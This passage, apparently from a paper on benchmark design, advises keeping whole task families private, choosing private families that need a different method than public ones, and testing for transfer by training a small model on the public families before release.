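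The strongest protection is to keep whole task families private, including the code that generates them. The private families should differ from the public ones in the method they require, not just in name or story. If HAS were public, REGEX would be a poor private family because practice on one can prepare a model for the other. COMPR would be better because it requires a different method.

A test maker can check this before publishing by training a small model on the public families and testing it on the private ones. Each DELTA training run took 16 GPUs about three days for 1,000 steps, which many research groups can afford. If the small model's score on a private family rises sharply, it has learned too much of that family's method from the public tasks, and the test maker should keep a different family private.
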